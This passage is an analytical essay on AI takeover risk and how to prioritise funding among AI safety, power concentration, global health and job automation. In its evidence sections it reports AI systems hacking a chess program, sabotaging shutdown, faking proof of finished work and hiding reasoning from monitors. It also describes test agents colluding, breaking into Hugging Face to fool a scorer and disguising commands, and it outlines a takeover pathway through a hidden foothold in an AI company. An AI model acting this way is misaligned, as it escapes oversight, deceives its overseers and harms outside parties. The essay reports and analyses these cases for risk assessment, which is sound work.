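In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that seeks some power may still stop far short of world domination. The takeover argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power (or something like it) to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

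One argument for this claim is that developers can't specify exactly what they want, so their systems will end up misaligned, with goals that differ from the intended ones. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree, but misalignment can be as minor as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Catastrophe requires a system that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or that wants something else so badly that this desire outweighs everything. The standard examples of misspecified goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to leave no tomatoes visibly unwatered and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Language models understand instructions far better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o,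 by then far from the best model, whether it would do this. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

The other argument is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might turn out to care about:

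Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward from acting as well as possible starting from s, and R(s) is the part the agent gets for being in s. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Shutdown has the fewest options, since an agent that is off stays off. Suppose an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is shutdown, and five different rewards are assigned to them at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward one time in five, so the agent does best by staying on four times out of five.

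Thorstad objects that power in this sense includes the power to save whales or benefit humanity, so an agent can seek it without doing harm. He also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Under the theorem's way of counting, most agents would then go to Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to remove, or the number of states is weak evidence of what agents will do.

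Thorstad's last objection is that agents don't get their values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than harm her, and that isn't luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her. This objection seems right, and it makes the theorem much weaker evidence about AI systems that developers have trained with some care.

The argument from misalignment holds up better. A model can explain morality without acting on it, just as a historian can explain how slave owners justified slavery without defending it, to use an example from 80,000 Hours. A system that understands our values could even use that understanding to appear safe until it no longer had to. 80,000 Hours also responds to the bank robbery example, arguing that people are similarly capable and gain a lot by cooperating, which gives them reasons for restraint that a far more capable AI system might not share.

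Thorstad may also be asking for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. A single power-seeking system could be enough if a company runs millions of copies of it, although it would be less likely to succeed if most other systems were on our side.

Showing that an argument for a danger is incomplete doesn't mean the danger is improbable. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training doesn't reward a model for secret murder plots and so is unlikely to produce such plots, but they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

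### What AI systems have done so far

A few years ago, people who worried about takeover had little direct evidence for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many cases in which AI systems had exploited badly specified goals. An agent in a boat-racing game, for example, learned to go round in circles hitting targets because that earned more points than finishing the race. But Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, and she called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The researchers she interviewed were worried mainly because of the conceptual arguments.

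The newer evidence, much of it collected by 80,000 Hours, is more worrying. Some models asked to win at chess hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down. One company told the evaluation group METR that an agent asked to change a web app had instead made a mock-up and presented a screenshot of it as proof that the work was done. When OpenAI researchers tried training models not to think about misbehaving in their written reasoning, some hid the thoughts and misbehaved anyway.

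AI models often recognise when they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to trust and bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a model may only be role-playing. Some of the most alarming behaviour also becomes much less common when researchers remove leading instructions.

Researchers have not found a model with a coherent, open-ended goal that it pursues regardless of the latest prompt. 80,000 Hours also sees no substantial evidence that models develop dangerous power-seeking without prompting, or that they systematically try to undermine human control. METR reported in May 2026 that no major AI company had seen a clear case of agents seeking long-term power in real use or training.

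The absence of AI attempts to take power so far is only mildly reassuring. A system that wanted power would have little reason to try to take it before it had a decent chance of succeeding, so a dangerous system that was still too weak might make no attempts. But if such goals were common, we would probably expect some clumsy early attempts, so their absence is some evidence that these goals are not common.

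### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know this was happening. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

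The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found this motive in 97 of them. It also found that 66 had a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because a goal as modest as passing a test gave the agents a reason to gain access to other people's computers.

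The agents generally recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused on principle to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been manipulative. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised. The disguises the investigators found were small trials, meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

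The break-in happened the month after Thorstad published his paper, and it weakens his argument that models with a good grasp of morality are unlikely to pursue a goal at the expense of everything else. These agents could explain what was wrong with the attack and still carried it out for a test score. But they showed nothing close to the catastrophic ambition that he says the takeover argument requires.

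Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the incident with the cheating known six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer, more capable models and gradually gain control of the company as people handed more work over to them. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same systems, the agents could seize power. She also notes that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term.

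Her 50% is an impression, since nobody knows how far away a takeover is or whether the remaining steps are as easy as the earlier ones. The incident is good evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, because it shows that a leading company can run systems whose misbehaviour it fails to anticipate or notice. It is less informative about the fifth, which concerns the step from doing damage to taking control. It is also the sort of early warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to correct the problem.

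The investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the team says the report notes any important redactions. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances, which is probably the most important question for anyone estimating the chance of a takeover.

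### What people have estimated

Several groups have estimated the risk numerically. 80,000 Hours reports the estimates from 2021 to 2023, which predate most of the evidence above. The most recent estimate is from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland.

| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
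|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Researchers who reviewed his report | 2021 | The same | From 0.00002% to above 77% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
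| Thousands of AI researchers, surveyed by Katja Grace | 2023 | An outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% (median) |
| 272 AI experts, surveyed by MIT FutureTech | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | 21.5% (mean) |

The last figure is the highest that any group gave, but it is an estimate of catastrophic harm, not of takeover. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost. The estimate also covers harm from criminals who misuse AI and from ordinary malfunctions. The 21.5% assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are. Even assuming practical safeguards, the experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. One of these was power centralisation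 and another was inequality and unemployment, so the study offers little support for ranking takeover above the problems that critics call neglected.

Cotra's warning is more recent and much more urgent. She wrote in August 2026 that the most advanced agents would likely be able to set up a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months. She was forecasting what agents could do, and gave no probability that they would go on to take over.

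### Why the numbers differ, and how to use them

Some of these estimates don't conflict, because they are about different events. A takeover that leaves most people alive counts towards Carlsmith's figure but not towards the tournament's. The estimates also cover different periods, from five years to most of a century.

Estimates differ enormously even when people assess the same argument and the same deadline. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the highest estimate was almost four million times the lowest. This is partly because the argument multiplies the probabilities of six premises, so differences over each one compound. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 96% ends up at 78%, while someone who gives each 7.6% ends up at about 0.00002%. There are no past AI takeovers to show whose judgement is better.

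Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who choose to work on AI risk are more likely to have already found the arguments convincing. Superforecasters have less of this problem, but they earned their reputations on questions that resolved soon enough to be checked. A good record on those questions may not carry over to forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

Anyone who uses these numbers to set priorities should check that the probability and the stakes refer to the same event. Multiplying 21.5% by eight billion lives would be a mistake, because hardly any of the catastrophes in that study would kill everyone. Even an estimate of takeover risk specifically needs adjusting before it can be used as an estimate of extinction risk. If humanity had an even chance of surviving a takeover, a 5% risk of takeover would mean a 2.5% risk of extinction by that route.

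It also makes sense to average the estimates one takes seriously instead of picking a favourite. Someone who finds the superforecasters' 0.38% and a figure of 10% equally credible should use about 5.2%. Very low estimates therefore do little to lower the average unless one is confident in them. But a few very high estimates can dominate the result, and the people who give them may be the ones selection has affected most.

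The choice of estimate hardly affects whether the danger deserves any attention, because even a 0.38% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 30 million expected deaths. It matters much more for how large a budget the problem should get, since removing a given share of a 10% risk does 26 times as much good as removing the same share of a 0.38% risk.

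## From a serious risk to a large budget

To decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, a donor who thinks it has a 5% chance of happening still needs to know how far another dollar would lower the risk and whether that dollar would do more good elsewhere. Steps 4 to 7 of the argument rely on the answers to both questions, which change from year to year because they depend partly on what everybody else is doing.

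### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems with a framework that Coefficient Giving devised and that 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out in quantitative form. They want to know the good done per extra dollar, or per extra person. That is very hard to estimate in one go, so they write it as a product of three ratios:

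good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The good done per extra dollar is the product of three ratios. The first, scale, is the good done divided by the share of the problem solved, or how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. The second, solvability, is the share solved divided by the proportional increase in resources. Many writers call it tractability, and 80,000 Hours measures it by asking what share of the remaining problem a doubling of effort would solve. The third, neglectedness, is the proportional increase in resources divided by the extra dollars spent. If a problem already receives R dollars a year, one more dollar raises its resources by the fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R. The share solved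 and the increase in resources cancel when the three ratios are multiplied.

Since the factors multiply, a problem can score very well on two of them and still be a poor choice. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is extremely hard to prevent. Neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, so it expects to find good opportunities that others have left alone.

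How someone defines a problem can change its rank. "Malaria" will look better than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health. All three factors therefore have to describe the same problem. Dividing the combined scale of all dangers from AI by the number of alignment researchers gives an answer that is much too high.

Indirect effort also complicates the estimate of R. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions, and some of that work is alignment research, even if they don't call it that. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort in R. It accounts for indirect effort by rating the problem as less solvable, since other people will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

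### Why the next dollar does less than the last one

Charities often run into diminishing returns. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a charity that can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and then $2 million in places with less malaria, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000. The cost per life saved also varies between real grants. In March 2024 GiveWell funded malaria medicine in the Nigerian state of Borno at an estimated $3,500 per life saved, and in Togo at $6,500.

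For research, the usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic. If spending R dollars solves a share of the problem equal to k × ln R plus a constant, one more dollar solves k/R. The value of that dollar is

scale × k / R,

which falls in proportion to what people already spend. Every doubling solves the same share of the problem, about 0.69k, whether it takes a field from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

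Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, called this a law of logarithmic returns, though only in the loose sense that Moore's law is a law. He expects it to hold where a field contains many different problems and people take the cheapest and best opportunities first. If it holds, a field whose budget grows exponentially should make progress at a steady rate. In the 1970s, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a roughly steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern, though possibly for other reasons.

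The law is least reliable in very new and very mature fields, and AI safety is fairly new. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who used the number of first-rate contributors as a proxy for progress and found that it followed a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in young ones. Under a square root, the value of the next dollar falls more slowly, as 1/√R. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's marginal returns as falling more slowly still, as 1/R^0.375.

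These differences matter when a field grows quickly. If its budget rises sixfold, the next dollar does 17% as much good as before on the logarithmic curve, 41% on the square-root curve and 51% on the GiveWell curve.

### What a billion dollars has to achieve

The case for AI safety can be compared with the best global health charities without counting future generations at all. GiveWell estimates that its top charities saved a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) in the grants it made from 2022 to 2024. Malaria medicine came to about $4,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 250,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, spending the billion on AI safety saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by

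250,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.003 percentage points,

or about one in 32,000.

Several details move this threshold a little. GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life instead of lives would raise it. Diminishing returns lower it, because nobody could spend another billion on malaria at $4,000 per life. GiveWell directed only $397 million to all its recommendations in 2024. The threshold is also for extinction, so if humanity has an even chance of surviving a takeover, the billion has to cut the risk of takeover by about 0.006 percentage points.

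Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars cuts the risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could. GiveWell distinguishes a charity's outputs, such as nets delivered, from outcomes, such as lives saved, and has evidence linking the two. AI safety has plenty of outputs. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), a $250,000 grant in 2019 helped start the training programme that became MATS. The programme has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 per cohort, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That growth is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much those people have reduced the risk of extinction.

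The table shows how the cost per life depends on two guesses. It assumes an additional $1 billion in spending and counts only people alive today.

| Share of the extinction risk that $1 billion removes | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,300 per life | $250 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $33,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 0.01% | $330,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 |

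If the risk is 5%, the billion has to remove only about 0.06% of it to match GiveWell, which seems a low bar. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the billion has to remove almost 1% of it, which is a lot to ask when the field has no agreed way to tell whether it has made progress.

In defending strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the risk was at least 0.1% and that a billion dollars would remove 1% of it. Counting only people alive now, that comes to 80,000 lives, or $12,500 each, roughly three times what it costs to save a life with malaria medicine. Their figures were meant to be cautious, and their argument also counted future people. But AI safety doesn't beat global health on every reasonable set of assumptions. For it to do so, the risk must be fairly high, the money must work rather well, or people not yet born must be given some weight.

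Experts disagree about whether spending on AI safety research is effective. According to 80,000 Hours, 70% of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's 2023 survey wanted safety research to get more priority, but most also said alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Some people think researchers can make almost no progress unless AI development stops. Research could also make matters worse, for instance by giving companies false confidence in a dangerous system, in which case the number in the first column would be negative.

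### What a government would pay

Spending on AI risk faces a much easier test when the spender is a government than when it is a donor choosing between charities. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, investing 5% of GDP a year could be justified. In his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

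If a life is valued at $10 million, a billion dollars is worth spending if it saves a hundred people, but at GiveWell's cost per life saved, it has to save 250,000 to be the better choice. Step 6, that large resources should go to reducing the danger, is therefore considerably easier to defend as advice to rich governments than as advice to donors who would otherwise fund malaria medicine.

But Jones's result also depends on how effective the spending is, and willingness to pay does not guarantee that there is anything useful to buy. One per cent of American GDP is around $300 billion a year. Nobody has a plan for spending that much on AI safety, and the field's largest private funder already has trouble finding enough staff to give away about $1 billion a year.

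### Where the money goes

That funder, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. This was faster than it had planned. In March its chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

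Individual grants have become very large. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research, received $160 million, almost as much as the 2024 total. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

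Funding for the other problems is much smaller or harder to identify. For power concentration, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* identifies only one public grant round as of September 2025, worth $4 million, though it says more money is available privately. One large effort outside effective altruism is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, that has pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's concerns as the arts, labour and work, democracy, education and security. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026) puts the first round of grants, announced in May 2026, at just over $18 million.

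| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (Coefficient Giving) | $168 million in 2024; $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Technical AI safety alone (Coefficient Giving) | $46 million in 2024; $157 million in 2025 |
| Biosecurity (Coefficient Giving) | $30 million in 2024; $65 million in 2025; over $150 million so far in 2026 |
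| Global health through GiveWell (GiveWell) | $175 million set aside for 2026 |
| AI-enabled power concentration (80,000 Hours) | One public round of $4 million as of September 2025 |
| AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security (MacArthur Foundation) | $500 million pledged over five years |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Coefficient Giving's are commitments, and some of the grants will pay for several years of work, so a billion dollars committed in 2026 means less than a billion spent that year. Its broad category also includes much besides alignment, and the line for technical safety alone is less than half as large in 2025. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is spread over five subjects, and only part of it bears on jobs or on who holds power.

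Spending on AI's economic effects is especially hard to estimate. Coefficient Giving is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and plans new programmes on the economics of AI, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of the grant those programmes will receive. Humanity AI's announcement doesn't give a separate sum for labour either. Governments spend vast amounts on unemployment benefits and retraining. Whether job automation counts as neglected depends heavily on whether this government spending counts as work on the same problem.

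The headcounts have similar problems. 80,000 Hours' earlier figure of about 300 people dates from 2022. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100, but only in organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours now thinks a few thousand people work on major AI risks, not all of them on takeover. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full-time. That excludes the judges, academics and campaigners who work against the abuse of power in general. It may also miss some people who work on takeover, since an audit that checks whether someone has tampered with an AI system's goals helps against both takeover and a human power grab.

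### A field that is less neglected than it was

AI takeover reached the top of effective altruists' lists when hardly anyone worked on it. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments are now about six times what they were in 2024. On the logarithmic curve, the next dollar would do about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024 if everything else had stayed the same. This estimate is rough because R should also include other funders' spending and perhaps past spending.

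Other things have changed too, though. Coefficient Giving says that more capable AI models have made experimental safety research easier, and that by early 2025 the main obstacles were a shortage of money and talent, rather than a lack of useful research directions as before. That would raise solvability. If advanced AI is closer than people thought in 2024, the danger may be greater and other people have less time to deal with it. The next dollar would be worth as much as it was in 2024 only if scale multiplied by solvability had risen about sixfold. That could have happened, but nobody seems to have shown that it did.

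People remain just as useful when the field has more money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also expects a wave of new donations. A skilled person who joins the field may therefore contribute much more than another donor, and using a single R for both can hide this difference.

80,000 Hours has responded to faster AI progress by concentrating further on AI. It made AI the focus of its strategy in 2025. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* explains that in 2026 the organisation stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours calls the approach of transformative AI "an all-hands-on-deck situation". It still lists junior jobs in those areas, mainly because they can teach skills that people might later use on AI.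 Few users will notice much difference, since about 88% already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI.

The organisation called it a fair objection that work outside AI remains much more tractable, but judged that the importance and urgency of AI outweigh this. In terms of the framework, AI's higher scale has to make up for its lower solvability and for an R that keeps growing, partly because 80,000 Hours is so good at recruiting. The manager of the job board says that AI safety remains very neglected. It is neglected compared with global health, on which the world spends about $300 billion a year by 80,000 Hours' figures. But by the same figures, which are older, spending against factory farming is under $100 million, perhaps a tenth of what one funder now expects to commit to AI safety in a year, so the case for AI over farm animals can no longer rest on neglectedness.

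### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill drew a different lesson from the growth of AI safety. In October 2025 he said that some people in effective altruism thought the movement had done its job by spotting the importance of AI early and could now fade away, while others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed that the movement instead work to make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well. That includes preventing human coups, deciding what character AI systems should have, protecting people's ability to reason, and working out what people may owe AI systems. He wanted about 15% of the movement's people to work mainly on problems outside its traditional causes, rising to 30% or more.

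His most striking claim was that the next person to enter one of these areas would generally do more good than someone who joined technical safety or safety-related governance. This was partly because safety already had a strong supply of recruits, with well-established fellowships and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including equity. Someone who turns down a job like that will probably be replaced by someone nearly as good, but hardly anyone is waiting to replace a person who decides not to study AI-enabled coups.

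The 1/R rule supports him, at least for power concentration. A few thousand people work on takeover and a few dozen on power concentration, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one. The funding ratio for 2025 is similar, with $351 million for takeover and the $4 million public round for power concentration. On the logarithmic curve, the next person therefore does more good on power concentration unless the product of scale and solvability is at least a hundred times as large for takeover. The threshold is ten times on the square-root curve and about six on the curve for GiveWell.

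The last two thresholds could plausibly be met. Someone might well think takeover is several times likelier than a permanent dictatorship, somewhat worse, and easier to make progress on, and these differences could easily multiply to a factor of ten. The hundred-to-one ratio also leaves out private funding and general work on keeping governments accountable. If counting these brings the total to even a tenth of the work on takeover, the logarithmic threshold falls to ten as well. The rule favours MacAskill's view but doesn't prove it.

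If returns are logarithmic in every problem, the best split gives each problem money in proportion to its scale multiplied by its solvability, because the next dollar then does equally well everywhere. If takeover scores ten times as high as power concentration on this measure, a $1 billion budget divided between them should give about $909 million to takeover and $91 million to power concentration. So a donor can firmly believe that takeover is the most important problem and still conclude that the others get far too little.

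MacAskill's 15% looks modest by the same rule. It is the right share if the new areas together are a little over a sixth as promising as everything else the movement does. Someone could accept that without agreeing with him that the new areas matter as much as alignment and engineered pandemics.

None of this determines which field a particular person should work in. 80,000 Hours notes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. That difference is as large as the gap in neglectedness, so a gifted alignment researcher who would be a mediocre political strategist should probably stay in alignment research.

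### Reasons to keep takeover first

The most practical objection to MacAskill is one he raised himself as the biggest note of caution: the newer areas can't absorb many people yet. They have few jobs, few fellowships and few experienced people to supervise newcomers, and he expected most of those interested to work on something else until the areas were ready. 80,000 Hours similarly advises most people to bear power concentration in mind for now without working on it directly. It worries that clumsy efforts could backfire, for example by publicising methods that would help someone seize power. The 1/R rule can't account for these problems. It implies that the first few people in an empty field are almost infinitely valuable, but they may spend two years working out which questions are useful.

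But the same was true of AI safety when Coefficient Giving began funding it in 2015, and MacAskill compares the newer areas to AI takeover in about 2014. Coefficient Giving says many of its best grants were possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation. It has traditionally tried to make the last dollar spent in each programme do equal good, but it now intends to focus less on this and more on building things that don't exist yet. On that view, low capacity is a reason to send people who can build capacity before sending a lot of money. Low capacity is a much stronger objection if AGI is only two or three years away, because the new organisations might not be ready in time.

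People who think takeover is very likely have a different reply. Work on the quality of the future helps only if humanity keeps control, so a high chance of takeover makes that work less valuable. MacAskill considered someone who puts takeover at 90% and expects other problems to destroy half the value of the future even if humanity avoids takeover. The expected value of the future is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% of its potential. An extra percentage point of survival adds half a point to this, while an extra point of quality adds only a tenth of a point. For someone who puts takeover at 5%, the extra point of quality adds almost twice as much as the extra point of survival.

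Even the pessimist has grounds for working on both problems. Eliminating takeover risk entirely would raise the value from 5% to 50%, but halving both problems would raise it to 41%, and halving two problems is probably easier than completely solving one. Toby Ord gave a starker example, in which humanity has a 90% chance of losing control and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance of squandering the future anyway. Solving either problem completely raises the chance of a very good future from 1% to 10%, while halving both raises it to about 30%.

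The last reply is that preventing takeover must come first because a failure there ends every other project. If AI systems have taken over, nobody will be redistributing income or defending elections. The arithmetic does little to support this order, because survival and quality are multiplied together, so a failure of quality loses as much as a failure to survive.

A better version of the argument is about which problems can wait. If humanity keeps control of AI, it can return to its other problems later, with more wealth and very capable AI systems to help. That is a fair reason to postpone problems that people can still correct later. A country that taxes AI profits too lightly in 2030 can raise the tax in 2035, although people who lost their incomes will have suffered in the meantime. The reasoning doesn't apply to a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, because that could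 happen in the same few years as an AI takeover and would be just as hard to undo.

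## Job automation

Job loss is the usual example of a problem that can wait. Whether it is a good example depends on how automation affects wages and whether anyone could repair the damage if machines did nearly all the work.

### How automation changes wages

Economists often analyse automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. In this model, production is a list of tasks, and firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines can do more of the tasks, workers lose those tasks and demand for their labour falls. Production also gets cheaper, so output grows and firms want more of the work that people still do. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes these as two opposing channels. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that new tasks may appear that people do better than machines.

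The average wage depends on output and on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

average wage = labour share × output ÷ number of workers.

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers, an output of $10 million and ten tasks that each take a tenth of all spending. People do six of the tasks and machines do four, so the labour share is 60% and the average wage is $60,000. Then machines take over two more tasks.

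| | Labour share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | $10 million | $60,000 |
| Output stays the same | 40% | $10 million | $40,000 |
| Output rises by 20% | 40% | $12 million | $48,000 |
| Output rises by 50% | 40% | $15 million | $60,000 |
| Output rises by 20% and people gain one new task's worth of work | 50% | $12 million | $60,000 |

If the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, output must rise by half to keep the average wage the same (0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5). At 2% annual growth, that takes about 20 years. If the labour share had not changed, wages would have grown by 50% over the same period.

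Automation is worst for workers when it saves firms little money. Suppose firms automate tasks worth 1% of spending, and machines do them 30% more cheaply. The labour share falls from 60% to 59%, which by itself lowers wages by about 1.7%, while output rises by only about a third of one per cent. Wages would rise only if the machines did the work for less than a fifth of what workers cost.

That result depends heavily on holding the number of machines fixed. If investors keep adding machines until the return on them drops back to its old level, the savings go to workers, because labour is then the only thing in short supply. With a 30% saving on both tasks in the example, the average wage eventually rises to about $72,000. This requires about 2.7 times as many machines, and output reaches nearly $18 million. Workers can therefore lose for years from a change that later makes them richer,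 and those who gain may be different people from those who lost.

The later gain also requires some tasks that machines cannot do. Once a machine can do everything, no employer has much reason to pay a worker more than the machine costs. If a machine does a year of somebody's work for $5,000, that person can earn roughly $5,000 at most, however rich the economy has become. Customers might still want a human being for some jobs, such as nanny or priest, but it seems unlikely that most people could make a living that way.

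### What has happened to employment since 2022

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could help with or take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

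Total employment among young workers fell by only about 2%, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Some of the gap could also come from new entrants taking less exposed jobs, which would raise employment in the comparison group. Experienced workers show no similar gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations.

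Whether AI caused the gap is harder to say. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. In one version of the analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs. In another sample of firms, the same adjustment reduced the estimated fall from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' employment, or AI itself may have done so, if AI is best at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at university.

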